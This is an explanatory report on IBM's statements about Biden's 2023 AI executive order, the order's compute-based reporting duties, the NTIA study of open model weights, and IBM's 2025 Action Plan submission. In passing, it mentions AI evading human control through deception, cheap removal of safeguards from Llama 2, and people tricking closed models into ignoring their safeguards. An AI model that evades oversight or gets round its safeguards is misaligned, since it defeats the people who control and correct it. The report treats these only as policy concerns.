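# IBM's response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and to its revocation

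## What the order required and what IBM had already asked for

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It was the broadest action the US federal government had taken on AI. It assigned many tasks to federal agencies and imposed reporting requirements on companies that build or host very large AI models. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

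IBM backed the order, and its chairman and chief executive, Arvind Krishna, welcomed it in a statement that appeared in ChannelDrive's *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. By then IBM had been asking governments for a particular kind of AI rule for almost four years. Biden's order partly matched that request and partly conflicted with it.

IBM sells AI software, cloud computing and consulting to businesses and governments, and has little to do with consumer AI. It also publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. In 2023 it launched watsonx, a set of tools for building and supervising AI models. In *Why AI?*, Christina Montgomery (2023), then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, counted more than 4,000 governments and corporations among IBM's customers for AI and other new technologies, and mentioned work for NASA and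 for the US Navy's supply chain. She also helped lead IBM's internal AI Ethics Board and sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. So when the order was issued, IBM was a company the government might regulate, one of its suppliers, and an occasional adviser to it.

### The order's terms

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long and consists mostly of instructions to agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. That description fits the order as a whole, but a few provisions applied to companies.

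The most direct of these concerned "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The order counted one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

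Biden relied here on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, who owned the weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to disclose its location and total computing power, even if they weren't training a model.

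How large was large enough? Commerce was to settle the technical conditions later. In the meantime the order set interim thresholds:

- for a model, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences;
- for a cluster, machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

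A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the general model threshold. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that maximum. While the interim rule lasted, only developers above the thresholds had to report to the government on their models, and they did not need its permission to proceed.

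The order also proposed separate duties for cloud providers, which mattered to IBM because it rents out computing power. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test for such a model combined the 10^26 figure with the cluster threshold. Providers would also have to collect the same information from foreign resellers of their services, and stop supplying any that refused. A second proposal, due within 180 days, would require providers to ensure that those resellers verified each foreign customer's identity and kept records of names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. These duties would bind companies only once Commerce issued final rules.

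The other provisions that mattered to IBM formally bound only agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development, including procedures for red-teaming and a generative AI companion to its existing AI Risk Management Framework. Companies could ignore the guidelines, except that developers required to report on dual-use models had to include results from red-team tests based on NIST's guidance once it existed.

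Commerce had the same 270 days to consult the public on dual-use models with widely available weights and to report to the president with recommendations. The order cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" from such models and substantial security risks, such as users removing a model's safeguards. It did not restrict these models, so the effect on a publisher of open-weight models would depend on what the study recommended.

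The order also gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. Each agency would have to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these included checking data quality, testing for discrimination, telling people when AI was used and letting them appeal to a human. The guidance was also to recommend how agencies should apply those practices to AI they bought and how they should get independent evaluations of vendors' claims. Within another 180 days, the budget office had to develop a way to make agencies' contracts consistent with the guidance, so sellers such as IBM would face these rules as contract terms. The same part of the order also helped sellers by discouraging agencies from imposing general bans on generative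 AI and telling the government's purchasing arm to make commercial AI easier to buy.

### Precision regulation, from 2020 to the Senate

IBM called its own programme "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI according to their risk, not for the technology itself. The company had already applied the phrase to facial recognition in IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*. On 21 January 2020, Hagemann and Leclerc (2020) extended it to AI as a whole in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc ran the IBM Policy Lab from Washington and Brussels. MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation* describes the event at that month's World Economic Forum where IBM formally launched the lab. In Bloomberg's *The next frontier in tech policy*, Brody and Carville (2020) reported Hagemann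 and Leclerc's paper as a push for business to help government develop anti-bias rules.

IBM (2023) later posted a copy with slightly revised wording. Hagemann and Leclerc reasoned that no single rule could suit every industry that uses AI, so a company's duties should depend on the application and the company's role. They separated "providers", who contribute research and tools, from "owners", who train, run or control a model in commercial use. Every company would start with a rough assessment of potential harm, based on the intended use, the degree of automation and how heavily the user relied on the output. High-risk uses would then require a detailed assessment with auditable records. They also wanted companies to appoint a lead AI ethics official, disclose the purpose of their AI systems (though not source code), explain consequential decisions, and test for bias before and after release.

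IBM was calling for regulation in 2020, but much of what it described was voluntary. Companies could do the testing by following standards from bodies such as NIST, in the paper's words, "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". To encourage this, governments might offer some protection from liability to companies that certified their compliance.

By spring 2023, ChatGPT had shifted the debate towards the models themselves, and some researchers and executives wanted a six-month pause in training the most powerful ones. In *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*, Montgomery and Rossi (2023) opposed both a pause and broad regulation "at the technology level". Francesca Rossi was IBM's global leader for AI ethics. IBM made the same argument in a post, warning that technology-level rules would end in "whack-a-mole".

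Montgomery made this case to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane. She said the rules for each depend on the use. She also offered four principles.

Her first request was for different rules for different risks, with the strictest rules for high-risk systems. Her example of low risk was a chatbot that recommends restaurants or drafts an email, and her example of high risk was a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment.

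She also wanted the government to define the risks clearly, with guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, so that developers would know in advance which requirements applied. Regulators could judge risk partly by the size and likelihood of a possible harm.

On transparency, Montgomery asked Congress to require disclosure for certain uses of AI, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a human instead. Her written testimony also said that developers should have to disclose technical information about a model's development, performance and training data. That requirement would apply to a model whatever its use, which is a little inconsistent with her argument for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She left the developer requirement out of her spoken statement.

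Her fourth principle, "showing the impact", would have imposed the heaviest duty. For higher-risk uses, companies should have to conduct impact assessments and attest that they had done so. These are written studies of how a system performs on tests for bias and how else it might affect the public. Organisations using certain high-risk systems, such as those for law enforcement, should also keep monitoring and retesting them. The companies would do the assessments themselves, and Montgomery did not ask for an outside audit or government approval before release. She also said that companies active in AI "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance, including a lead ethics official and an ethics board or something like it, both of which IBM already had.

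At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Montgomery, by contrast, wrote in her prepared testimony that it would be "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications.

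Biden's order drew on both approaches. Its rules for agencies depended on whether a use affected rights or safety, which is close to precision regulation applied to the government itself. Its reporting duties depended on computing power, a property of the model, and applied before anyone had put the model to use. The wrench analogy works when somebody can name the risky use in advance, so it fits the reporting duties less well. Montgomery's high-risk examples (lending, hiring, housing and policing) were all uses that could be named in advance. Her prepared testimony does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, the main concerns behind the dual-use category.

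Senators sent follow-up questions, which Montgomery (2023) answered on 5 June in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, listing seven measures that IBM supported. Four restated her testimony. The three new ones were a mechanism for finding harms that existing regulators lacked the power to remedy, enforcement by expert agencies rather than private lawsuits, and federal preemption, under which a federal law would displace state laws on similar concerns. The last two needed an act of Congress, so an executive order could do little about them.

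She also disagreed with Altman on liability. He had told the senators that AI needed a new legal framework for harm, and she replied that existing common law would mostly be enough. She opposed extending Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, to AI. Asked about children's safety, she said that rules should target the companies that deploy AI systems to interact with people. *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, by Montgomery, Rossi and New, made the same recommendation for AI policy generally. Placing the duty on deployers is defensible, since they know how the system is used, but it also suits IBM, which supplies models and tools for other businesses to deploy.

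### "Smart regulation" and the White House commitments

Krishna set out his own version later in 2023, in an article calling on Congress and the administration to "enact smart regulation now". Its exact date is uncertain from the surviving reprints, but it very probably came out before the order, because in October 2023 Montgomery pointed readers to a piece by Krishna on effective AI regulation, apparently this one. A version published in the Philippines, Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, makes the same appeal to "policy leaders".

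Krishna argued that governments should regulate the risk of AI rather than algorithms. He cited the semiconductor industry as a precedent, saying the government never licensed the invention of new chips but did control when, where and how people used them. He also wanted the law to hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable. An employer using AI to hire could not claim immunity from a discrimination charge, and a developer whose financial algorithm promoted fraud should answer for the harm. This gave developers more responsibility than IBM's earlier advice about deployers had. It is only just compatible with the safe harbour proposed in 2020. Krishna ruled out a broad shield that applied "irrespective of reasonable care", whereas Hagemann and Leclerc had proposed protecting companies that could show care by meeting a standard.

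The third point was about licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing a model. Krishna rejected it outright. He argued that licensing would raise costs, hurt smaller companies and open-source developers, entrench a few large companies, and risk "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to their own benefit. IBM also had an interest in the issue because it published open-weight models. The order did not conflict with Krishna's position, since it required large developers to provide information but not to obtain licenses.

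IBM had meanwhile voluntarily accepted some obligations on AI models themselves. On 12 September 2023 it joined Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability in a second round of pledges, after seven other companies in July. The White House called the pledges a bridge to government action and said an executive order was coming in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), so IBM signed knowing that binding measures might follow.

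The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets out eight promises. The companies that signed would have insiders and outsiders red-team new models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others, and would share information about dangers with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. They also promised public reports on what their models could and could not do, research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect.

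Several of these promises, notably those on red-teaming and the security of weights, resemble the reporting requirements that the order imposed on large developers seven weeks later, but their scope was quite different. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the signatory's own most advanced model at the time. IBM's next flagship model could meet that condition while remaining far below the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, so the company had promised to test and publicly document models that it might never have to report to the government.

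## What IBM said when the order was signed

Krishna responded to the order with two statements, one four paragraphs long and the other a few sentences. Both praised the order, mainly for how it would address the government's own use of AI.

### Krishna's two statements

Krishna began the longer statement, which ChannelDrive reposted under his name, by saying that IBM was "proud to join President Biden" and many others at a White House event that day. Biden signed the order in the East Room that afternoon. According to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he thanked "all the businesses who are here" without naming any, so the evidence that IBM attended is its own statement.

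Krishna called the order's focus on federal use and procurement of AI "critical", because the government's "massive purchasing power" could "set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI". He didn't explain how, but presumably a vendor that must meet federal conditions to win contracts will often find it easier to sell everyone the same product.

He was also pleased that the order created opportunities for research on the safety of foundation models. But he added that "the best way to address potential AI safety concerns is through open innovation". He argued that an open-source ecosystem with many kinds of contributors would advance the science of AI safety faster and increase competition.

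Krishna turned to Congress at the end. He called the order "just the beginning" of ensuring responsible use of AI across the federal government, mentioned IBM's part in a recent forum hosted by Senator Chuck Schumer, and asked for a "risk-based approach to AI regulation" with "firm guardrails". He didn't use IBM's own term, "precision regulation", in either statement. IBM often treats the two terms as the same, but "risk-based" commits a company to less. A supporter of risk-based rules could still accept that a very powerful model is a risk before anyone has used it, whereas precision regulation bases the rules on how AI is used.

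The shorter statement appeared on the day of the signing in BigDATAwire's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI and Data Privacy Gets Mostly Favorable Reactions* (2023). Krishna said the order made the important point that the federal government would use only "responsible AI". He added that IBM supported the White House's voluntary commitments, which the company had signed in September, and that they matched its own long-standing practices. DBTA's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Create AI Regulations* includes one more sentence of this statement, in which Krishna said that those commitments and IBM's watsonx platform left the company "uniquely positioned" to help federal agencies. He used the same phrase in the longer statement, so both statements were partly a sales pitch to the government.

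IBM's original statements have not turned up. Its newsroom has a page titled *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, but there Krishna (2026) welcomed a different order, on AI and cybersecurity, in June 2026.

No statement on the 2023 order has been found from Montgomery either, who had presented IBM's case to the Senate in May. Her nearest public comments came a month before the signing, in an interview in the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* (2023). She said that regulators had "far more important near-term issues" to focus on, such as making AI transparent and explainable, and objected to a handful of powerful companies writing the rules. These comments weren't a reaction to the order, but they suggest that she gave lower priority to its concern with models that might help build weapons or evade human control.

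### How other companies and groups reacted

On 31 October the White House (2023) published a list of supportive reactions from members of Congress, companies, unions and advocacy groups. The list did not quote IBM, but it gave no criteria for inclusion and omitted other supporters. Of the eight companies that made voluntary commitments in September, it included only Adobe. OpenAI was also absent, although *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong* (Jones, 2023) reported that a spokesperson had told Fortune the company was "grateful" for the administration's leadership.

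Microsoft's response was similar to IBM's. Its president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward" and said it built on the voluntary commitments. He also said that AI would lower the government's costs and improve its services. Microsoft, like IBM, had products to sell to the government, and Smith said the company looked forward to working with US officials.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, was more guarded. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said it was still "reviewing" the order but was confident that its "long-standing AI responsibility practices" would fit the order's principles. Krishna had made a similar claim about how IBM's practices fit the voluntary commitments. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, was the most enthusiastic executive on the list. He called the order "the gold standard" for regulating AI at that moment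 and praised its "scoped oversight focused on practical risks".

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed the order outright. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* (2023). He argued that many rules already governed AI, that the government should have worked out how to apply them first, and that broad new measures would keep new competitors out of the market.

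IBM had used some of the same arguments. Krishna had warned that licensing would entrench large companies, and Montgomery had told senators that existing common law could mostly handle liability for harm. But Krishna opposed a system of government permission, which the order did not create, while Szabo objected to the order itself. A trade association's members also don't necessarily share its position. Meta, Google and Amazon belonged to NetChoice and also to industry groups that welcomed the order, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023).

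Other critics wanted more regulation. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights credited Biden with first steps, BigDATAwire reported, but said that AI companies should ultimately have to prove their products safe and effective, as makers of drugs and airplanes do. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the order "only a first step" and no substitute for agency rules and legislation. Krishna also wanted Congress to act, but he had rejected licensing, and requiring companies to prove safety before release would be close to licensing.

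### The statements compared with the order

Krishna commented on only a few of the order's provisions.

| What the order did | What Krishna said about it in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Set rules for agencies' use and purchase of AI | Called this focus "critical" |
| Commissioned guidelines, benchmarks and test facilities for AI models | Welcomed new opportunities for safety research |
| Began a public consultation on open-weight models | Did not mention it, but argued for "open innovation" |
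| Required reports from developers of dual-use foundation models | Nothing |
| Required reports from owners of very large computing clusters | Nothing |
| Proposed duties for cloud providers with foreign customers | Nothing |
| Addressed civil rights, privacy, workers and immigration | Nothing |

The most substantial part of Krishna's support was his praise for the procurement rules. They depended on how an agency used AI, as IBM wanted, and IBM would have had to meet their conditions under its own government contracts.

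Most of the research he welcomed was work for government bodies. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directed NIST to create benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, "with a focus on capabilities through which AI could cause harm". It directed the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and to consult private AI laboratories and outside evaluators where appropriate. A company like IBM could take part in such work without accepting any new duty.

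Krishna's comment on open innovation addressed a question the order had left undecided. When he made it, the Commerce Department had not yet begun its consultation on open-weight models, which was to consider possible "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" for managing them. There is a good argument for his view. Outside researchers can examine a model much more closely if they have its weights, and more researchers will probably find more flaws.

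But this doesn't address the order's concern about users removing safeguards. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone with a copy can try to remove the protections. Better safety research might make that harder, but Krishna didn't discuss the problem. IBM also didn't apply the principle to all of its own products. It offered its first Granite language models to customers through watsonx, and IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models* (2024) described the company as "a major provider of proprietary LLMs" (large language models).

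The most important omission was the reporting duty on developers, which depended on a model's computing power rather than its use. The provision was not obscure. Neil Serebryany, chief executive of the AI security company CalypsoAI, told Jones that this was the first executive order he had seen with "a legal requirement" as well as recommendations, and that the government could sue companies that failed to comply.

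Biden described the duty in stronger terms than the order's text supports. According to the White House transcript of the signing, he said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and share "rigorous independent test results". The text required developers to report test results, but it set no pass mark and did not require independent testers. Until NIST had written its guidance, a company had to report only the relevant tests it had already chosen to run. This requirement was much easier for IBM to accept than the one Biden described, which would have been close to the licensing that Krishna had rejected.

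Krishna's statements are weak evidence that he left the duty out because he disagreed with it. None of the companies and business groups on the White House's list mentioned it either, and people writing a short statement of welcome usually mention only the parts they like. IBM also had a simpler reason not to dwell on the duty, because its models were far too small to trigger it.

### Whether the reporting duty reached IBM

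Readers can check the size of IBM's 2023 models against the order's threshold using a common rule of thumb. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. About two of the six are for running the text through the model, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the parameters.

IBM announced its first Granite models in September 2023. According to IBM's *Building AI for business*, they had 13 billion parameters and IBM had trained them on 1 trillion tokens. The calculation is then:

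6 × (13 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 7.8 × 10^22 operations

The order's general threshold was 10^26 operations, about 1,300 times as many. This is an estimate and not a figure that IBM published.

The technical description of the training run in *Granite Foundation Models* gives 1.25 trillion tokens, not 1 trillion, which raises the estimate to about 9.8 × 10^22. The paper also reports that IBM's researchers used 256 Nvidia A100 processors for 1,056 hours at 120 teraflops, or 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second. If that was the speed of each processor, the whole run took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/860 of the threshold, and the same processors would have needed about a century to reach 10^26.

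IBM later produced a second version by continuing the training to a total of 2.5 trillion tokens. The two methods give between 2.0 × 10^23 and 2.4 × 10^23 operations for that model, less than 1/400 of the threshold.

These totals are close to or above the order's lower threshold of 10^23, but that threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It did not cover Granite, which IBM trained on English text, including biomedical papers, and computer code. A 13-billion-parameter model also might not have met the order's definition of a dual-use model, which required dangerous capabilities and at least "tens of billions" of parameters.

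The duty to report large clusters was also far from applying to IBM. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. IBM trained the first Granite models on 256 A100s. Even if each could in theory run three times as fast as it did in that training, a cluster would have needed nearly 280,000 of them to reach the threshold.

IBM also offered its customers other companies' models, including a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. This did not bring IBM under the rule, because the duty fell on a model's developer, not on a company that hosted it. IBM said in September that it was preparing more models of its own, so the rule could have applied to it later, but only after an enormous increase in scale.

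One of the cloud proposals, which required identity checks on foreign resellers' customers, was more likely to affect IBM. It had no computing threshold and would have applied whether or not a customer was training AI. If Commerce had finalized the rule, IBM could have faced new compliance work however small its own models were. Krishna did not mention this proposal either.

So IBM could welcome the order without expecting to file any reports on its models. Krishna's support may still have been sincere, but it shows less than the same support would have from a company that had to hand over its training plans and test results.

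### The CNBC interview

Krishna addressed the duty about five weeks later in a CNBC interview. Gairola (2023) summarised his comments on 8 December in *IBM CEO Says All AI Regulations, Even President Biden's Latest Executive Order*. Two days later, Plowden (2023) confirmed the interview in *IBM was early to AI, then lost its way*, a post on IBM's community site, but covered only IBM's business, including Krishna's claim that watsonx's third-quarter bookings were in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

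Krishna told CNBC that all regulation would be "imperfect" because no document could capture every subtlety of such a fast-changing technology, but he thought safeguards were better than none. According to Gairola, he supported the requirement for AI companies to disclose their safety testing to the government. This went further than his October statements, which praised the order without mentioning that requirement. However, Gairola's account is second-hand and gives no sign that Krishna endorsed the computing threshold that determined which companies had to report.

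In the same interview he argued for regulating according to risk rather than technology. The two positions are only loosely consistent, since the duty depended on computing power. One way to reconcile them is to treat computing power as a rough proxy for risk, as the order did. Another is to distinguish giving the government information from accepting limits on what a company may build. Krishna had opposed licensing, which would impose such limits, and IBM's voluntary commitments already involved sharing information.

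He also said that companies should be accountable for their AI models and suggested that they could be legally liable for what the models did. In an article earlier in 2023, he had also wanted both developers and deployers to be held responsible for harm. The order created no such liability, and a general AI liability law would have been up to Congress or the states.

Krishna worried mainly that proprietary information might become public. He thought companies should be able to compete with their own methods without having to publish them. The order required developers to report to the government, not to the public, but the reports would cover training plans and security measures that a company might well want to keep secret. IBM was already fairly open about the data it used, which was a sensitive subject. *Granite Foundation Models* lists the 14 datasets behind the first version and describes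 how IBM filtered them. Krishna's objection was to compulsory publication of a company's methods, so he could still support confidential reports to the government.

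## The order in force, its revocation and IBM's first proposals to the new administration

Biden's order remained in force for just under fifteen months, while agencies worked on the tasks it set. The most important task for IBM was the study of open-weight models. Krishna did not mention the study when he praised "open innovation" in October 2023, but IBM soon took part in it.

### The AI Alliance and IBM's comments to agencies

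On 5 December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI development. Meta was a natural partner because it published the weights of its Llama models. The Alliance files its own comments with the government, which show what the group was willing to support but aren't statements by IBM.

IBM also commented in its own name when NIST, the standards agency, asked the public how it should carry out its tasks under the order. NIST's list of responses includes one from IBM dated 1 February 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta commented too, so this was a routine step for a large AI company.

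The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation on open weights. It invited comments until 27 March 2024 on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and on how the government should regulate them. The full text of IBM's comment has not been found, but the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises it in one sentence. IBM asked the government to preserve and prioritise the benefits of open innovation, which it listed as greater AI safety, national competitiveness, and wider access to a more transparent technology. Krishna had said something similar in October.

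Some other companies were more specific. According to the same list, the data company Databricks wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level" and to place obligations on deployers. The AI Alliance asked for independent research into "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models or older tools such as search engines.

### NTIA's conclusion on open weights

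NTIA received 332 comments and published its findings on 30 July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) compared three approaches: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act on them, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time", because the evidence did not show that restrictions were warranted. The evidence did not rule out restrictions in the future, however. An accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) limited the advice to "currently available systems".

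The agency took the risks seriously, noting that researchers had trained the safeguards out of one 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But people can also trick closed models into ignoring their safeguards, and American restrictions would achieve less if other countries kept publishing similar models. Restrictions would also hinder outside safety research and strengthen the few companies that could afford to build large models alone.

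NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might reveal that a model is dangerous only after somebody has built or released it. To partly address this, it proposed using the best closed models as an early warning, since their abilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. It wanted the government to encourage independent or government audits of certain closed models and, where appropriate and legally possible, to require them. It also recommended criteria for deciding which models needed testing before their developers released the weights.

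This was a good result for IBM, which publishes open models. Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, welcomed the report in a statement quoted in Axios' *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024). He argued that technology built by a community offered "the best way to grow AI responsibly" and limit misuse, and he called for the government to invest faster in adopting open-source AI. The AI Alliance also welcomed the report. It quoted the main recommendation in full, including the words "at this time", and listed IBM's Granite among its examples of open models. The first Granite models had been proprietary, but IBM had since released open ones.

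### The proposed reporting rule

Work on the duty to report on very large models went more slowly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), with comments due by 11 October.

*BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Akin Gump, set out the terms. Every quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any models or computing clusters above set thresholds that they planned for the following six months. The bureau would then send them follow-up questions. The thresholds for computing power were the same as in the order's interim rule, but the minimum network speed for a cluster rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some slower clusters.

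No comment from IBM on this proposal has turned up, though it may have filed one. IBM had little direct reason to object, since its 2023 Granite models were far too small to trigger a report. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### Krishna's remarks after the 2024 election

Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024, having promised to scrap Biden's AI order. A week later Krishna told a business conference that he hoped for "a lot more innovation and less regulation" and called both good for business. According to Yahoo Finance's *IBM CEO on Trump* (2024), he was talking about business regulation in general and about mergers, not about the AI order. He said companies could take more risk on acquisitions if the regulatory and antitrust process became more certain. IBM's own purchase of the software company HashiCorp was still awaiting clearance.

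The reporter, Seana Smith, brought up the AI order in her own account of what Trump had promised, and she reported no comment on it from Krishna. Krishna's tone had changed since 2023, when he urged Congress to "enact smart regulation now". But a chief executive can want both faster merger reviews and rules for AI, so the interview is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about the order or AI regulation.

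### What Trump revoked and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. That ended the president's instruction to Commerce to collect reports from developers of dual-use models, and the proposed rule never took effect. But the revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the order.

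Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, ordering officials to review all actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new policy. The budget office had 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, the part of Biden's programme that Krishna had praised most.

The new order also called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The plan was meant to sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, according to *Comments Received in Response to* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks.

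Some of the earlier work survived for the time being. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework predated Biden's order and did not depend on it. NIST's companion guide to generative AI, written under the order, remained available, as did NTIA's report. The National Science Foundation also continued the pilot that the order had required for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data.

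No IBM statement on the revocation has turned up, so it is unclear whether the company welcomed or regretted it. IBM's next major policy document did not mention Biden's order or its revocation.

### The submission of February 2025

That document, dated 28 February 2025, was IBM's response to the administration's request for ideas for the Action Plan. It was one of 10,068 responses the government published. Montgomery, by then IBM's chief privacy and responsible technology officer, signed it. The available copy of IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) is a repost, but its main recommendations match those Axios reported in *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* after reviewing the filing.

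In her covering letter Montgomery wrote that a "permissive regulatory regime" would bring "a flourishing American Golden Age" of innovation and prosperity. In October 2023 Krishna had asked Congress for "firm guardrails". Montgomery now wrote of "reasonable guardrails", and only where existing law left a gap. She set out four priorities:

- faster adoption of American open-source AI;
- an "AI diplomacy" strategy to promote American technology and standards abroad;
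- risk-based regulation, with a federal law that preempts state AI laws;
- much wider use of AI in government operations.

To speed up AI adoption, IBM wanted the Trump administration to fund the National AI Research Resource, which Biden's order had started, and to consider a national strategy for computing power.

Montgomery relied on NTIA's work in a similar way. IBM was right that the agency had advised against restricting open model weights, but it presented a provisional judgment as a settled one. Montgomery quoted NTIA as concluding that "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights". The main recommendation in NTIA's report ends with "at this time", a limit her version lacks. She also wrote that the report affirmed the "value and safety" of open AI, but NTIA had found too little evidence to rule restrictions in or out.

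Montgomery also overstated the findings of a study by the research institute RAND. She wrote that leading models gave people planning biological attacks no advantage over simple Google searches. The RAND researchers had compared teams who planned attacks with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. That was reassuring about the models they tested, but it didn't show that those models gave no help at all, or how much help later models would give.

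The submission did address users' ability to remove an open model's safeguards, a problem Krishna had passed over in 2023. Montgomery pointed to research on "self-destructing models", which developers train to be harder to adapt for harmful purposes, and argued that this work was possible only because the researchers had access to open weights. That is a benefit of openness, but the technique was still experimental, while removing safeguards from Llama 2 was already cheap.

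IBM wanted future export restrictions to cover hardware but not model weights or software. Montgomery argued that if developers around the world build on American open models, the United States will have more say over how the technology develops. Rivals can also benefit from those models. NTIA's report cites a comment in which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models of similar quality.

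For hardware, Montgomery suggested limiting how many graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, a target country could run together in one data centre or region. The limit would apply regardless of what the processors were used for, much like the cluster threshold in Biden's order. IBM could defend this as national security policy and not ordinary regulation, but Montgomery didn't discuss the tension with the company's rule of regulating how AI is used. The proposal also suited IBM, which published model weights and would have faced fewer restrictions on doing so.

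IBM asked Trump to clarify one exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of export controls that Biden's administration had issued in its last days, but did not ask him to repeal the rule. The exception allowed exports of small amounts of computing power, and IBM wanted confirmation that sellers could use distributors as long as they knew who the final recipient was.

**Government use.** The fourth priority was also a sales opportunity for IBM, as were the Biden procurement rules that Krishna had praised. IBM recommended that agencies replace their old custom-built systems with shared platforms that private companies host. It suggested using AI to detect fraud, modernise software, strengthen cybersecurity, run personnel services and automate manual tasks such as data entry.

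But in 2023 Krishna had said that government purchasing could "set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI", whereas in 2025 Montgomery wrote mainly about cost and speed. She noted that the platforms met federal security standards, but did not mention three of the minimum practices in Biden's order: testing for discrimination, telling people when an agency used AI, and letting them appeal to a human.

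### How the submission compares with the 2023 testimony

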